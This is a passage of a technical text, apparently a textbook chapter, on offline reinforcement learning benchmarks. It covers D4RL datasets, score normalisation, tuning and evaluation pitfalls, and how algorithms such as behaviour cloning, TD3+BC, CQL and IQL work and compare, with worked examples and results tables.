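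Suppose a motor accepts torques from −1 to 1. In some state, one policy always applies −0.8 and the other always applies 0.8, and either choice works if the robot follows it through. The dataset contains both equally often. Behaviour cloning commonly trains a network to output one action, a, with the smallest average squared error:

½(a − 0.8)² + ½(a + 0.8)² = a² + 0.64

The error is smallest at a = 0, but no recorded agent applied zero torque in this state, and doing so may make the leg buckle. The clone can therefore do worse than either policy it imitates.

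Predicting a bell curve instead of a single action has the same problem. The best-fitting curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so zero torque is still the most likely action, about 1.6 times as likely as either recorded one. A policy that can put separate peaks at −0.8 and 0.8 avoids the error, as does an algorithm that uses the rewards to pick one of the two.

The two policies' actions conflict only in states that both policies visit. Once the expert is running faster than the medium policy ever does, the robot's speed identifies which policy was acting, and the network can learn both behaviours. Conflicts are most likely near the start of an episode, because every episode begins in almost the same posture. In Hopper's medium-expert data, 68% of episodes come from the medium policy, so a clone's first actions tend to be closer to that policy's, even though each policy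 supplied half of the steps.

Medium-replay data probably cause a milder version of the problem. Successive policies in one training run resemble each other, so their actions in a given state should spread out more evenly instead of forming two clusters. A wide bell curve can cover that spread, but it also assigns probability to the early policies' poor actions.

Pessimistic algorithms can make the same error. Those that keep the agent close to an estimate of the behaviour policy also pull it towards zero torque if that estimate is a single bell curve. Fu and colleagues expected such methods to struggle when the data contain poor episodes, which was one reason they included the mixed datasets.

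### Measuring quality and coverage

Labels like "medium" combine how good the recorded behaviour is with how much of the problem it covers, although the two can vary separately. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes a tension between them, because a learner needs good actions to copy, but to outperform the recorded agent it also needs data on actions that agent would not normally take.

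Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure for each property. Trajectory quality (TQ) places the average return of the dataset on a scale between a poor policy and an expert:

TQ = (average return − poor policy's return) / (expert's return − poor policy's return)

When the poor policy is a random one, TQ is D4RL's normalised score divided by 100. The v2 medium datasets have a TQ of 0.41 for HalfCheetah, 0.44 for Hopper and 0.62 for Walker2d.

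State-action coverage (SACo) counts the different state-action pairs in a dataset and divides by the count in a reference dataset of the same size:

SACo = unique pairs in the dataset / unique pairs in the reference dataset

Schweighofer and colleagues used the replay data from a whole training run as the reference, since they expected it to be the most diverse. They then built 150 datasets in six simple environments and trained each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset, for a total of 6,750 runs.

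One of the environments is a small grid in which the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava. The replay data contain roughly 1,385 different state-action pairs. The expert data contain only about 112, for a SACo of 0.08, and the random data contain about 1,865, for a SACo of 1.35. In the results below, a score of 1 matches the best policy found online. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network and no pessimism, and CQL is the pessimistic method from the original D4RL tests.

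| Algorithm | Trained on random data | Trained on expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| DQN | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| CQL | 0.63 | 0.65 |

DQN did well on data from unskilled policies and failed on expert data, which contained few bad moves that could have corrected its overestimates. Behaviour cloning showed the opposite pattern. The same tendencies held across the 150 datasets, and methods that stay near the behaviour policy did well when the data had high quality, high coverage or moderate amounts of both. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) similarly reports that DQN needed coverage even when the data were rich in rewards, while CQL learned from good episodes with or without coverage.

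Random behaviour does not guarantee wide coverage. In another of the six environments, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A random policy never builds up enough momentum, and its data cover only about a quarter as many state-action pairs as the replay data. Similarly, Hopper's random policy tries many different torques, but only in postures near the start, because it falls after about 22 steps.

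Schweighofer and colleagues also applied their measures to D4RL's v0 locomotion data, using published scores. The performance of behaviour cloning again followed TQ closely, and SAC trained offline beat a random policy only where SACo was high. Unlike in the simple environments, no algorithm came close to the online agent without a large share of expert data. They suggest that useful movement is only a small part of what a robot could do, so broad coverage may add few examples of it.

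Coverage is also harder to define for robots. States and torques are continuous, so almost every recorded pair is unique, and researchers have to sort the values into bins before counting. Hopper's states and actions together have 14 dimensions. With ten bins for each, there are 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so a million steps can cover at most one in a hundred million of them. A SACo value for Hopper therefore depends heavily on bin width and is useful only for comparing datasets with the same bins.

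Whether quality or coverage matters more seems to depend on the task. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), a study of decisions in very large populations, found that coverage predicted performance well and quality only weakly, except at the extremes of expert and random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found the same for factory scheduling and attributed it partly to every recorded schedule having the same number of steps. HalfCheetah episodes also all have the same length, but Hopper and Walker2d episodes vary. According to the scheduling study, neither measure shows whether the data are dense around the states that a good policy would visit.

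### Changing the share of expert data

D4RL's medium-expert datasets mix medium and expert data in a single ratio. Hong and colleagues tried several ratios, mixing random data with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% expert or medium data, to test how well algorithms use a few good episodes among many bad ones. This matters because good data are often expensive to collect.

They summarise each dataset with a quantity called return positive-sided variance (RPSV), which measures how far the better episodes lie above the average:

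RPSV = E[(G − Ḡ)²₊]

Here G is the return of an episode, Ḡ is the average return, and the plus sign means that episodes below the average count as zero. Suppose a novice always gets a return of 0, an expert always gets 1, and the expert supplies a fraction p of the episodes. The average is then p, each expert episode exceeds it by 1 − p, and the RPSV is p(1 − p)². This is zero when the data is all novice or all expert, and largest when p is one third.

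For Hopper v2, with returns on D4RL's scale divided by 100, the RPSV is 0.00003 for random data, 0.0066 for medium, 0.019 for medium-replay, 0.064 for medium-expert and 0.0008 for expert. Returns vary little in both the random and expert data, and neither contains episodes much better than its average. An algorithm can gain a lot by picking out the better episodes in the medium-expert data.

The next table gives scores on mixtures of random and expert data for plain behaviour cloning and for a version that samples good episodes more often.

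| Share of expert data | Hopper, plain | Hopper, weighted | HalfCheetah, plain | HalfCheetah, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 4 | 97 | 2 | 14 |
| 10% | 5 | 103 | 2 | 68 |
| 50% | 4 | 110 | 80 | 92 |
| 100% | 109 | 108 | 92 | 92 |

With half expert data, plain cloning scores 80 in HalfCheetah but only 4 in Hopper, probably because of episode lengths. Hopper's 50% mixture appears to split the steps evenly between expert and non-expert data. Expert episodes are much longer, so only 2.2% of the episodes would be the expert's. Hong and colleagues list a return positive-sided variance (RPSV) of 0.025 for this mixture. The formula gives 0.021 if the steps are split evenly and about 0.125 if the episodes are.

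In that case, about 98% of the recorded starts show random behaviour, so the clone learns to act almost at random from the starting posture. It falls before it reaches any state where most examples come from the expert. In HalfCheetah, the two policies contribute equal numbers of starts, and a poor start does not end the episode.

The weighted version changes how often the program draws each episode. In its simplest form, an episode's weight grows with exp(G/α), where G is the episode's return rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours good episodes. With α at 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for two of their algorithms, the best episode has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the worst. The scores in the table come from a variant that first subtracts the return expected from the starting state, so that an episode isn't favoured for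 starting in a good state. Weighting also helped three offline reinforcement learning algorithms, including CQL, but it made little difference to them on D4RL's regular datasets, which contain more good episodes.

Hong and colleagues plotted performance against each dataset's average return and found that, beyond a certain point, performance fell as the return rose. They suspect that datasets beyond that point cover too few states and actions.

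Weighting episodes by return can also favor lucky actions over actions that are better on average. In a counterexample from Hong and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.6, and another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Keeping only episodes with a return above 0.8 leaves only those where the second action gave 1, so its average reward appears to be 1 instead of 0.5. The method's guarantee therefore assumes a deterministic environment. The method still beat uniform sampling in simple control tasks where a random action replaced the agent's choice 10% of the time.

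The method also needs complete episodes, because the full return can't be calculated from a fragment. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023) therefore built a second type of mixture from short segments of D4RL episodes. These segments start at many different postures and speeds. Returns in the whole-episode mixtures formed roughly two clusters, one for each policy, but the segments had mostly low returns with a long tail of higher ones, so no clear gap separated the good data from the bad.

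## How a D4RL score is computed and how agents are tuned

A good episode earns a return of about 3,200 in Hopper, 12,000 in HalfCheetah and 1 in AntMaze, so raw returns are hard to compare across tasks. Fu and colleagues convert an agent's average return to a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

The "score" on the right is the agent's average undiscounted return. The random score is the average return, over 100 episodes, of an agent that picks every action uniformly at random. The expert score depends on the domain:

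| Domain | What a score of 100 stands for |
|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | The average return of a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent |
| Adroit | The average return of a policy that first imitated human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning |
| Maze2D, Flow | The average return of the hand-designed controller that collected data |
| AntMaze, FrankaKitchen, CARLA | An estimate of the highest possible score |

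Scores can fall below 0 or above 100. In the 2020 tests, one algorithm scored 196.4 on a Flow merging task, and another scored −91.2 on the ring road, far worse than random driving.

In AntMaze, an episode returns 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the score is the percentage of successful episodes. The raw and normalised results for FrankaKitchen are consistent with a maximum return of 4, one for each object in place. A score of 50 therefore means that the robot places two objects per episode on average. It may place two every time, or all four in half of its episodes and none in the rest.

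### Reference values for the walking robots

Fu and colleagues keep the reference returns in infos.py, a file in the D4RL code. The first two columns of numbers below show these values for the three robots, as listed in *SR-Reward* (2025). The last column shows the average return of each v2 expert dataset on the same scale.

| Robot | Random return | Expert return | Return per point of score | Score of the v2 expert data |
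|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −20.272 | 3,234.3 | 32.5 | 108.5 |
| HalfCheetah | −280.178 | 12,135.0 | 124.2 | 88.1 |
| Walker2d | 1.629 | 4,592.3 | 45.9 | 107.2 |

BCQ, an algorithm that restricts the agent to actions resembling the recorded ones, earned an average return of 1,752.4 on Hopper's medium data in the 2020 tests. Its score was

100 × (1,752.4 + 20.3) / (3,234.3 + 20.3) = 54.5

The same calculation shows an error in the 2020 tables. CQL's raw return of 2,557.3 on Hopper's medium data converts to 79.2, but the table of normalised scores lists 58.0. Its raw return on Walker2d's medium data converts to 58.0, but the table lists 79.2. One of the two tables evidently has these entries swapped.

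According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021), each walking robot has a single pair of reference returns for all its datasets, while Maze2D's references vary by dataset. A score of 60 therefore means the same return on Hopper's random data as on its expert data. An agent that matched the recorded expert's average return would score 88 in HalfCheetah and about 108 in the other two tasks, rather than 100.

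### What an average hides

An agent that scores 100 in nine Hopper episodes and 10 in a tenth, because it falls early, averages 91. An agent that scores 91 every time and never falls has the same average. The D4RL score does not include conditional value at risk (CVaR), which over the worst 10% of episodes would be 10 for the first agent and 91 for the second.

The average also combines how well a robot moves with how long it stays upright. In the v2 data, Hopper's medium policy earns a reward of about 3.1 per step and the expert about 3.6, so the medium policy hops nearly as well until it falls. It scores only 44 because it falls after 457 steps on average. A slower agent that earned 1.4 per step and stayed upright for all 1,000 steps would also score 44, but someone who cared about falls would much prefer it.

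Published tables often include a standard deviation, but it may measure the spread between training runs rather than between episodes. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) reimplemented ten algorithms and trained each five times per locomotion dataset. On Hopper's medium dataset, MOPO, which learns a simulator from the data, averaged 46.6 with a standard deviation of 51.1. The five runs must have ended far apart, so a user who trains once could get a score far from the average.

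A D4RL score doesn't count safety violations either, whereas DSRL reports a normalised cost beside the reward.

### Choosing settings without a simulator

Every offline algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher fixes before training. One example is the constant 4 in the penalty of 4/√n described earlier. With that constant, the walking robot chose the long step, which was the best action. With a constant of 40, the long step's value would drop to 6.1 − 40/10 = 2.1 and the short step's to 5.0 − 40/20 = 3.0, so the robot would choose the short step. The researcher cannot tell from the data alone which constant is right.

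Researchers usually train an agent with several settings, run each version in the simulator and publish the best result. A hospital could do this only by treating patients with each candidate policy. Fu and colleagues warned that tuning in the simulator creates unrealistic expectations of how an algorithm will perform when nobody can test it first.

They proposed a split as a remedy. Researchers may tune an algorithm on a set of training tasks, and must then run it without further tuning on separate evaluation tasks:

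| Domain | Tasks for tuning | Tasks for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Hopper, Ant |
| Adroit | Pen, door | Hammer, ball |
| Maze2D | The three standard mazes | Separate evaluation versions |
| AntMaze | The six standard datasets | Separate evaluation versions |

From the start, the split omitted FrankaKitchen, Flow and CARLA. Fu and colleagues published results for 42 tasks, but these exclude 13 of the split's 23 evaluation tasks, including all those for Ant, a four-legged robot, and all the evaluation mazes. They mostly ran existing code with its default settings, so they never demonstrated a full comparison of agents tuned on one set of tasks and tested on the other.

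Later researchers seem to have made little use of it. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) write that researchers commonly report the best result from a hyperparameter search, often without saying how many settings they tried. Jackson and colleagues found much the same in 2025. They give the example of ReBRAC, an algorithm that adds imitation penalties to value learning, and whose published settings differ between D4RL datasets. They consider an algorithm retuned for each task to be, in effect, a different method each time.

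Training code can also contain information from the simulator. Jackson and colleagues point out that earlier model-based methods, which train on episodes generated by a learned model, copied the rule for ending an episode from the real simulator. In Hopper and Walker2d, that rule defines a fall. An offline user with only the recordings would have to learn it from the data. Jackson and colleagues also copied the rule to keep their results comparable, but they advise against doing so in future work.

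### How the ranking depends on the tuning budget

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov asked how well an algorithm would do if a user could try only a few of its policies in the real environment. They call the number of trials, B, the online evaluation budget. A researcher first trains N policies with different settings, measures the average return of each and sorts them from worst to best. If V₁ to V_N are these returns, the expected best result from B random picks is

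Σ Vᵢ × [(i/N)ᴮ − ((i − 1)/N)ᴮ]

The sum runs over all N policies, and the bracket is the probability that policy i is the best of the B picks. Suppose one of ten settings scores 100 and the other nine score 50. The expected best score is 55 with one trial, 70.5 with five and 82.6 with ten. A rival algorithm that scores 70 with any setting is the better choice for a user with up to four trials. A paper that reports only the best result would still show it 30 points behind.

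The same thing happened with real algorithms in Hopper. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the method to results from a benchmark that Qin, Gao and colleagues introduced in *NeoRL* (2021), which uses the same three robots as D4RL's main locomotion tasks. The table gives expected raw returns:

| Algorithm | Settings tried | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 8 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
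| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 18 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

CQL's best result is 30% better than behaviour cloning's. But with four trials, CQL is expected to reach only 2,161, slightly less than behaviour cloning achieves with three.

The comparison is uneven because CQL was tried with ten times as many settings as cloning. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC (an online algorithm with an added imitation term) equal search budgets on simulated stock trading, energy management and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when the budget was small.

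They acknowledge that their measure has a safety drawback. It records only the best policy found and ignores what the other policies did during their trials. With a budget of eight, a user runs eight untested policies and keeps one, and in a car or a hospital the other seven could do serious harm.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also assume that a single trial reveals a policy's true average return. Jackson and colleagues instead let the user see only the noisy return of one episode at a time. They took ten algorithms and nine D4RL datasets from the locomotion, pen, kitchen and maze tasks. For each pairing, they trained 20 policies, with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers, and saved the returns of many test episodes. They then simulated a user choosing among eight of these policies with a bandit algorithm, which picks one policy to run for each episode and favours those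 that have done well or had few trials. After each episode, they recorded the true average return of the policy that currently looked best. They repeated the simulation 500 times.

No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first at some budget on five of them, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions, did so on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, the three model-based algorithms never ranked above sixth of the ten and did not beat cloning. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion.

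In some cases, more testing at first led to worse choices. On Hopper's medium data, ReBRAC produced some policies with lower average returns than the best ones but higher maximum returns, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies. Suppose four good policies always score 95, and four distractors score 105 in a fifth of episodes and 60 in the rest, for an average of 69. If the user tests one randomly chosen policy for one episode, it is a distractor half the time, and the expected true average is 82. If the user tests every policy for one episode, at least one distractor scores 105 with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. The user then picks a distractor, so the expected true average drops to about 80. Further episodes correct the mistake, but a user who can run only a few may stop before then and deploy the less reliable policy.

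### Estimating a policy's value from the data

A user who can't run any trials has to rank the candidates by off-policy evaluation. One common method, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), trains a network to satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the candidate policy would take in the next state. The user averages the resulting values over recorded states and selects the policy with the highest average. Unlike Q-learning, FQE takes no maximum over actions, but it still has to extrapolate to unrecorded ones, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate again favours overestimates.

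Qin and colleagues tested FQE on nine Walker2d datasets. For each, they collected policies from all their algorithms at many points in the second half of training and compared FQE's ranking with the true returns. The average rank correlation was −0.005, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is expected from a random one. On a scale where the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1, the policy FQE ranked first averaged 0.09, compared with 0.43 for a random choice. FQE's top-ranked policy did worse than a random choice on all nine datasets.

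Those first choices almost certainly did worse than the behaviour policies that generated the data. The highest of the nine scores was 0.274, which would mean a return of about 1,400 even if the best candidate had matched the benchmark's expert, whose return was 5,143. The behaviour policy for that dataset earned 2,936. The same calculation puts the first choice below the behaviour policy on the other eight datasets too.

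Results on other tasks are less discouraging. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov cite a 2020 study by Paine and colleagues in which value estimates selected policies better than other methods did in simulated robot tasks. In their own tests, no selection method was best in every case, and random selection was often competitive when the budget was small. The simple method of picking the policy whose actions differ least from the recorded ones often did reasonably well on energy management and industrial control. This method makes a collapse in performance less likely, but it favours policies that improve little on the data.

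D4RL has limited support for research on this problem. It includes trained reference policies and performance measures, but only for a few locomotion tasks.

### Beating the behaviour policy

The normalised score compares an agent with an expert, whose performance may be out of reach when the data are poor. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore measured returns relative to the best policy that collected the data. Comparing an agent with the policy that collected its data also fits one meaning of "safe", which is that the new policy does no worse than the old one.

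The result depends on what counts as the old policy. Qin and colleagues built NeoRL to resemble a working system that logs its own behaviour. They trained agents to about 25%, 50% and 75% of expert level and recorded 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes from them. In the robot tasks, they added noise to 20% of the actions. The noise lowers the recorded return, so an offline agent can beat the recordings just by acting without it.

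On one Hopper dataset of 999 high-quality episodes, the noisy behaviour policy averaged a return of 1,551, and the same policy without noise averaged 2,294. Behaviour cloning does not use rewards, but it reached 2,354, 52% more than the recorded return, because imitating the average action largely cancelled out the noise.

Across the 51 datasets in NeoRL, CQL beat the recorded return on 48 and the noise-free policy on 45. A model-based method that stays close to a cloned policy beat them on 40 and 33 respectively. Qin and colleagues compared six offline algorithms with cloning on every dataset, and the algorithm did no better in 153 of the 306 comparisons. Only CQL was significantly better than cloning overall. These figures favour the algorithms because Qin and colleagues chose the settings by running policies in the simulator for 1,000 episodes each. NeoRL is still in use, and *Model-based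 Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for instance, reports results on NeoRL's three robots with D4RL's normalised score.

On D4RL's medium data for Hopper, TD3+BC scored 62.3 in tests by Jackson and colleagues, which presumably used v2. This was 18 points above the recordings' average of 44, but behaviour cloning scored 55.7, so imitation alone accounts for about 11 of the 18 points. Cloning may gain here for the same reason as in NeoRL, since the SAC agent that made the recordings is designed to vary its actions.

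### Mismatched versions and simulators

Scores for the same algorithm on the same named dataset can differ widely if they come from different releases of the data. *d3rlpy* (2021), a paper on a software library for offline reinforcement learning, reports a rerun of TD3+BC on the v0 data beside the published scores. The last column below adds the results from Jackson and colleagues.

| Dataset | v0, published | v0, rerun | Jackson and colleagues (presumably v2) |
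|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 99.5 | 95.9 | 62.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 31.4 | 31.4 | 51.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.2 | 112.3 | 105.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.8 | 42.4 | 48.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 25.2 | 26.4 | 78.4 |

The two v0 columns agree within four points despite the different code, so the much larger gaps in the last column probably come from the data. The v2 release repaired the Hopper data and enlarged the medium-replay datasets. If a new algorithm scored 78 on Walker2d's v2 medium-replay data, it would match TD3+BC on the same data but appear three times as good when compared with TD3+BC's published v0 result. On Hopper's medium task, comparing across versions would make the new algorithm look worse relative to TD3+BC than it is.

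Version changes are less drastic in other domains. *Value Memory Graph* (2022) reports that the newer AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and Adroit releases contain the same transitions as the old ones and correct only accompanying information, such as wrong termination steps. These corrections can still affect training because Q-learning relies on the terminal flags.

Scores can depend on the simulator version even when the data are the same. The robot-learning software project robomimic ran four algorithms on v2 data and got scores similar to those in the TD3+BC paper, except for a few in HalfCheetah. The project suspects the difference came from its newer version of mujoco-py (2.1.2.14 instead of 1.5). Running the same trained policies under both versions would test this directly.

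Minari scores may also not be comparable with D4RL scores, because the reference returns can differ. According to Farama Foundation's *minari functions*, each dataset may have its own reference scores, and Minari can estimate a missing random score by running a random policy. In HalfCheetah, a policy with a return of 12,135 scores 100 in D4RL but about 75 against Minari's stronger expert, if the random reference stays the same. Readers could convert one score to the other if they had the raw returns and the simulators matched.

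## How reward-seeking methods work and how they compare on each mixture

A reward-seeking offline agent needs some defence against overestimating the value of actions, and the main families of methods use different ones. In the earlier example, a walking robot's data contain 400 short steps worth 5 each, 100 long steps worth 6 each and no jumps. Ordinary Q-learning overrates a jump at 8, while a good method chooses the long step.

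### Imitating the best episodes

The simplest approach is to clone only the best episodes. 10% BC keeps the tenth of episodes with the highest return and trains a policy on them by supervised learning. It has no value function that could overestimate the value of the jump. But the method selects whole episodes, so it throws away a good long step if the robot fell later in the same episode.

Decision Transformer keeps every episode and labels each step with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from the return-to-go, the state and the preceding steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as return-conditioned sequence modelling. For continuous actions, the objective is roughly

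minimise E[(a − π(return-to-go, state, earlier steps))²]

The network learns what the recorded agents did when they went on to earn a given return. At test time, the user asks for a high return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the robot earns it.

Both methods have trouble with stitching. In the earlier example, one recording runs from A to B and another runs from B to C, where the reward is 1. No step near A has a return-to-go of 1, so an agent at A that is asked for a return of 1 has no example to follow.

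### Staying close to the data

BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones in the current state. Another network adjusts the proposals slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested a simpler version without the adjusting network:

π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among M draws from a cloned policy

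The robot copies the data when it makes one draw (M = 1), but with M = 10 the draws include a long step 89% of the time, and the robot then takes it. The draws can include a jump only if the cloned policy produces one by mistake. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite problem without randomness, an exact version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

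BEAR (bootstrapping error reduction) lets the policy choose its own actions but limits how far their distribution can move from the recorded one:

maximise E[Q(s, π(s))] while the discrepancy between π and the data stays small

It measures the discrepancy by comparing a sample of the policy's actions with a sample of actions from a model of the behaviour policy.

TD3+BC is simpler still. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, an online algorithm that trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. They added one term to the policy's objective:

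maximise E[λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²], where λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)|)

The training objective favors actions with high estimated values but penalizes any departure from the recorded action a. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Fujimoto and Gu set it to 2.5 throughout, after trying five values on two Hopper datasets.

Suppose the recorded torque is 0.2 and the network estimates the value of a torque x as 100 + 10x. Plain TD3 would push the torque to its limit of 1. With an average value of about 100, λ is 0.025, and the objective is highest at x = 0.325, a small move from the recorded torque toward higher estimated value. If every reward were ten times larger, λ would be ten times smaller and the chosen torque would not change. Fujimoto and Gu also rescaled each feature of the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which helped a little on many tasks.

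ReBRAC, introduced in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), extends TD3+BC with design choices from later work. It penalises departures from the data when it computes the value targets as well as when it trains the policy.

### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

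minimise α E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here a is a recorded action, the sum runs over all possible actions a′, and the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher estimated value than the recorded ones.

The robot's learned values are 5.0 for the short step, 6.1 for the long step and 8.0 for the jump. Their smooth maximum is 8.2 and the average over recorded actions is 5.2, a gap of 3 that training reduces. The penalty lowers the jump's value with a gradient of size 0.83α, and raises the short step's value with 0.76α and the long step's with 0.08α. The second part of the objective keeps the values of the two recorded actions near those observed, but there are no recorded jumps to keep the jump's value from falling.

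The penalty favours common actions over rare ones, so its weight, α, can change which action the robot chooses. If the targets stay fixed at 5 and 6, the long step ends up valued about 0.3 higher than the short step when α is 0.3. When α is 1, the short step is valued about 0.3 higher, and the robot chooses it even though it is the worse action.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the average value CQL assigns to its policy is no higher than the policy's true value, though CQL can still overestimate the value of individual actions. They also proved that CQL's policy is "safe" in the sense of Laroche and colleagues, and that more data reduce the part of the permitted shortfall caused by sampling error. Neither result covers a cost separate from reward.

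### Learning only from recorded actions

One-step methods never ask for the value of an unrecorded action while they train the value network. They estimate the value of the behaviour policy itself, from the equation

Q(s, a) = r + γ × the average of Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the recorded agent took next. They then improve the policy once, with a constraint that keeps it near the data, and stop. BCQ, TD3+BC and CQL instead alternate between estimating values and improving the policy many thousands of times.

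Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that this alternation amplifies errors. If the network makes similar errors whichever policy it evaluates, those errors act like a false extra reward, which tends to be largest where data are scarce. Each improvement then moves the policy towards the false reward and into regions further from the data, where the errors are larger still.

A grid example shows how repeated policy improvement can spread overestimated values. One good square always gives a reward of 1, while the many bad squares give rewards that average −0.5 but vary widely. In 100 recorded episodes, a few bad squares looked good by chance. The policy did best after a single improvement, and further rounds spread the overestimates across the grid. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the value network from repeated training also overestimated returns, while networks trained from scratch on separate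 data did not show the same upward bias.

A single improvement has its own limit, because it values each state by what the recorded agents did next, including their mistakes. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) tries to estimate the best recorded continuation while still using only recorded actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate network V for the value of a state:

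V: minimise E[w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²], where w = τ if Q(s, a) > V(s), and 1 − τ otherwise

Q: minimise E[(r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

policy: maximise E[exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) × log π(a | s)]

With τ at 0.5, V(s) is the average over recorded actions. A higher τ counts underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which raises V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action. Statisticians call the result an expectile. For the robot, the calculation leaves out the jump and gives a V of 5.20 with τ at 0.5, 5.37 at 0.7, 5.69 at 0.9 and 5.96 at 0.99.

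The policy then clones the recorded actions, giving much more weight to those with values above V. With β set to 3, as in the locomotion tasks, the robot takes the long step 83% of the time, although long steps make up only 20% of the data.

IQL needs both V and Q because outcomes can depend on luck. If it took a high expectile over observed outcomes, an action that led to a good state once by luck would get a high value. It therefore averages over what happened after each action and applies the expectile only across actions.

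Many later methods reuse IQL's value learning with a different kind of policy. Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action, so they can output a torque of −0.8 on one draw and 0.8 on the next instead of averaging them to 0. Generating an action this way usually takes several passes through a network. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) proposes a flow policy that needs only one pass and uses IQL's values to identify the better recorded actions. The paper describes the expectile as more conservative than an average, but any expectile above 0.5 is at least as high as the average. It is conservative only compared with a maximum over all actions, recorded or not.

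### The first results, from 2020

Fu and colleagues published the first scores, on v0 data. BRAC penalises differences from the behaviour policy, either in the policy's objective (BRAC-p) or in the value estimates (BRAC-v). Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) clones actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. For CQL on Walker2d medium, the table below uses the score that matches its raw return.

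| Method (v0 data) | HalfCheetah medium | HalfCheetah medium-expert | Walker2d medium | Walker2d medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 36.1 | 35.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| BEAR | 41.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 40.1 |
| BRAC-p | 43.8 | 44.2 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| BRAC-v | 46.3 | 41.9 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| AWR | 37.4 | 52.7 | 17.4 | 53.8 |
| BCQ | 40.7 | 64.7 | 53.1 | 57.5 |
| CQL | 44.4 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 111.0 |

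Behaviour cloning and both versions of BRAC gained almost nothing from the added expert data. In HalfCheetah, no method scored above 65, although Fu and colleagues describe half the data as expert. Only CQL and AWR improved by more than ten points on both robots.

Kumar and colleagues reported even larger leads for CQL on mixed data, but one of their comparisons appears to contain a copying error. In their Walker2d results, each of the five earlier methods has exactly the same score on medium-expert data as on medium-replay data. BRAC-v is listed at 0.9 on medium-expert data, where Fu and colleagues measured 81.6. CQL still has the highest score there, but its lead is much smaller than the table shows.

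The results on equal mixtures of random and expert data are more convincing. CQL scored 92.5 in HalfCheetah, 91.1 in Walker2d and 110.5 in Hopper, while the best scores among the other methods were 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1, respectively.

Other researchers could not always reproduce CQL's scores. Using the released code, Fujimoto and Gu got 27.1 on HalfCheetah's v0 medium-expert data, compared with the published 62.4. They also found that CQL's scores fell sharply on many tasks when they removed changes that had little to do with its central idea, such as a larger network and a period of pure imitation at the start of training.

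### Scores on the v2 data

Kostrikov and colleagues compared the main families of methods on v2 data, using some results from their own runs and some from the methods' developers. The last column below adds the return of the best recorded episode, converted to the same scale.

| Dataset (v2) | BC | 10% BC | Decision Transformer | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | Best recorded episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
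| HalfCheetah medium | 42.6 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 47.4 | 45.0 |
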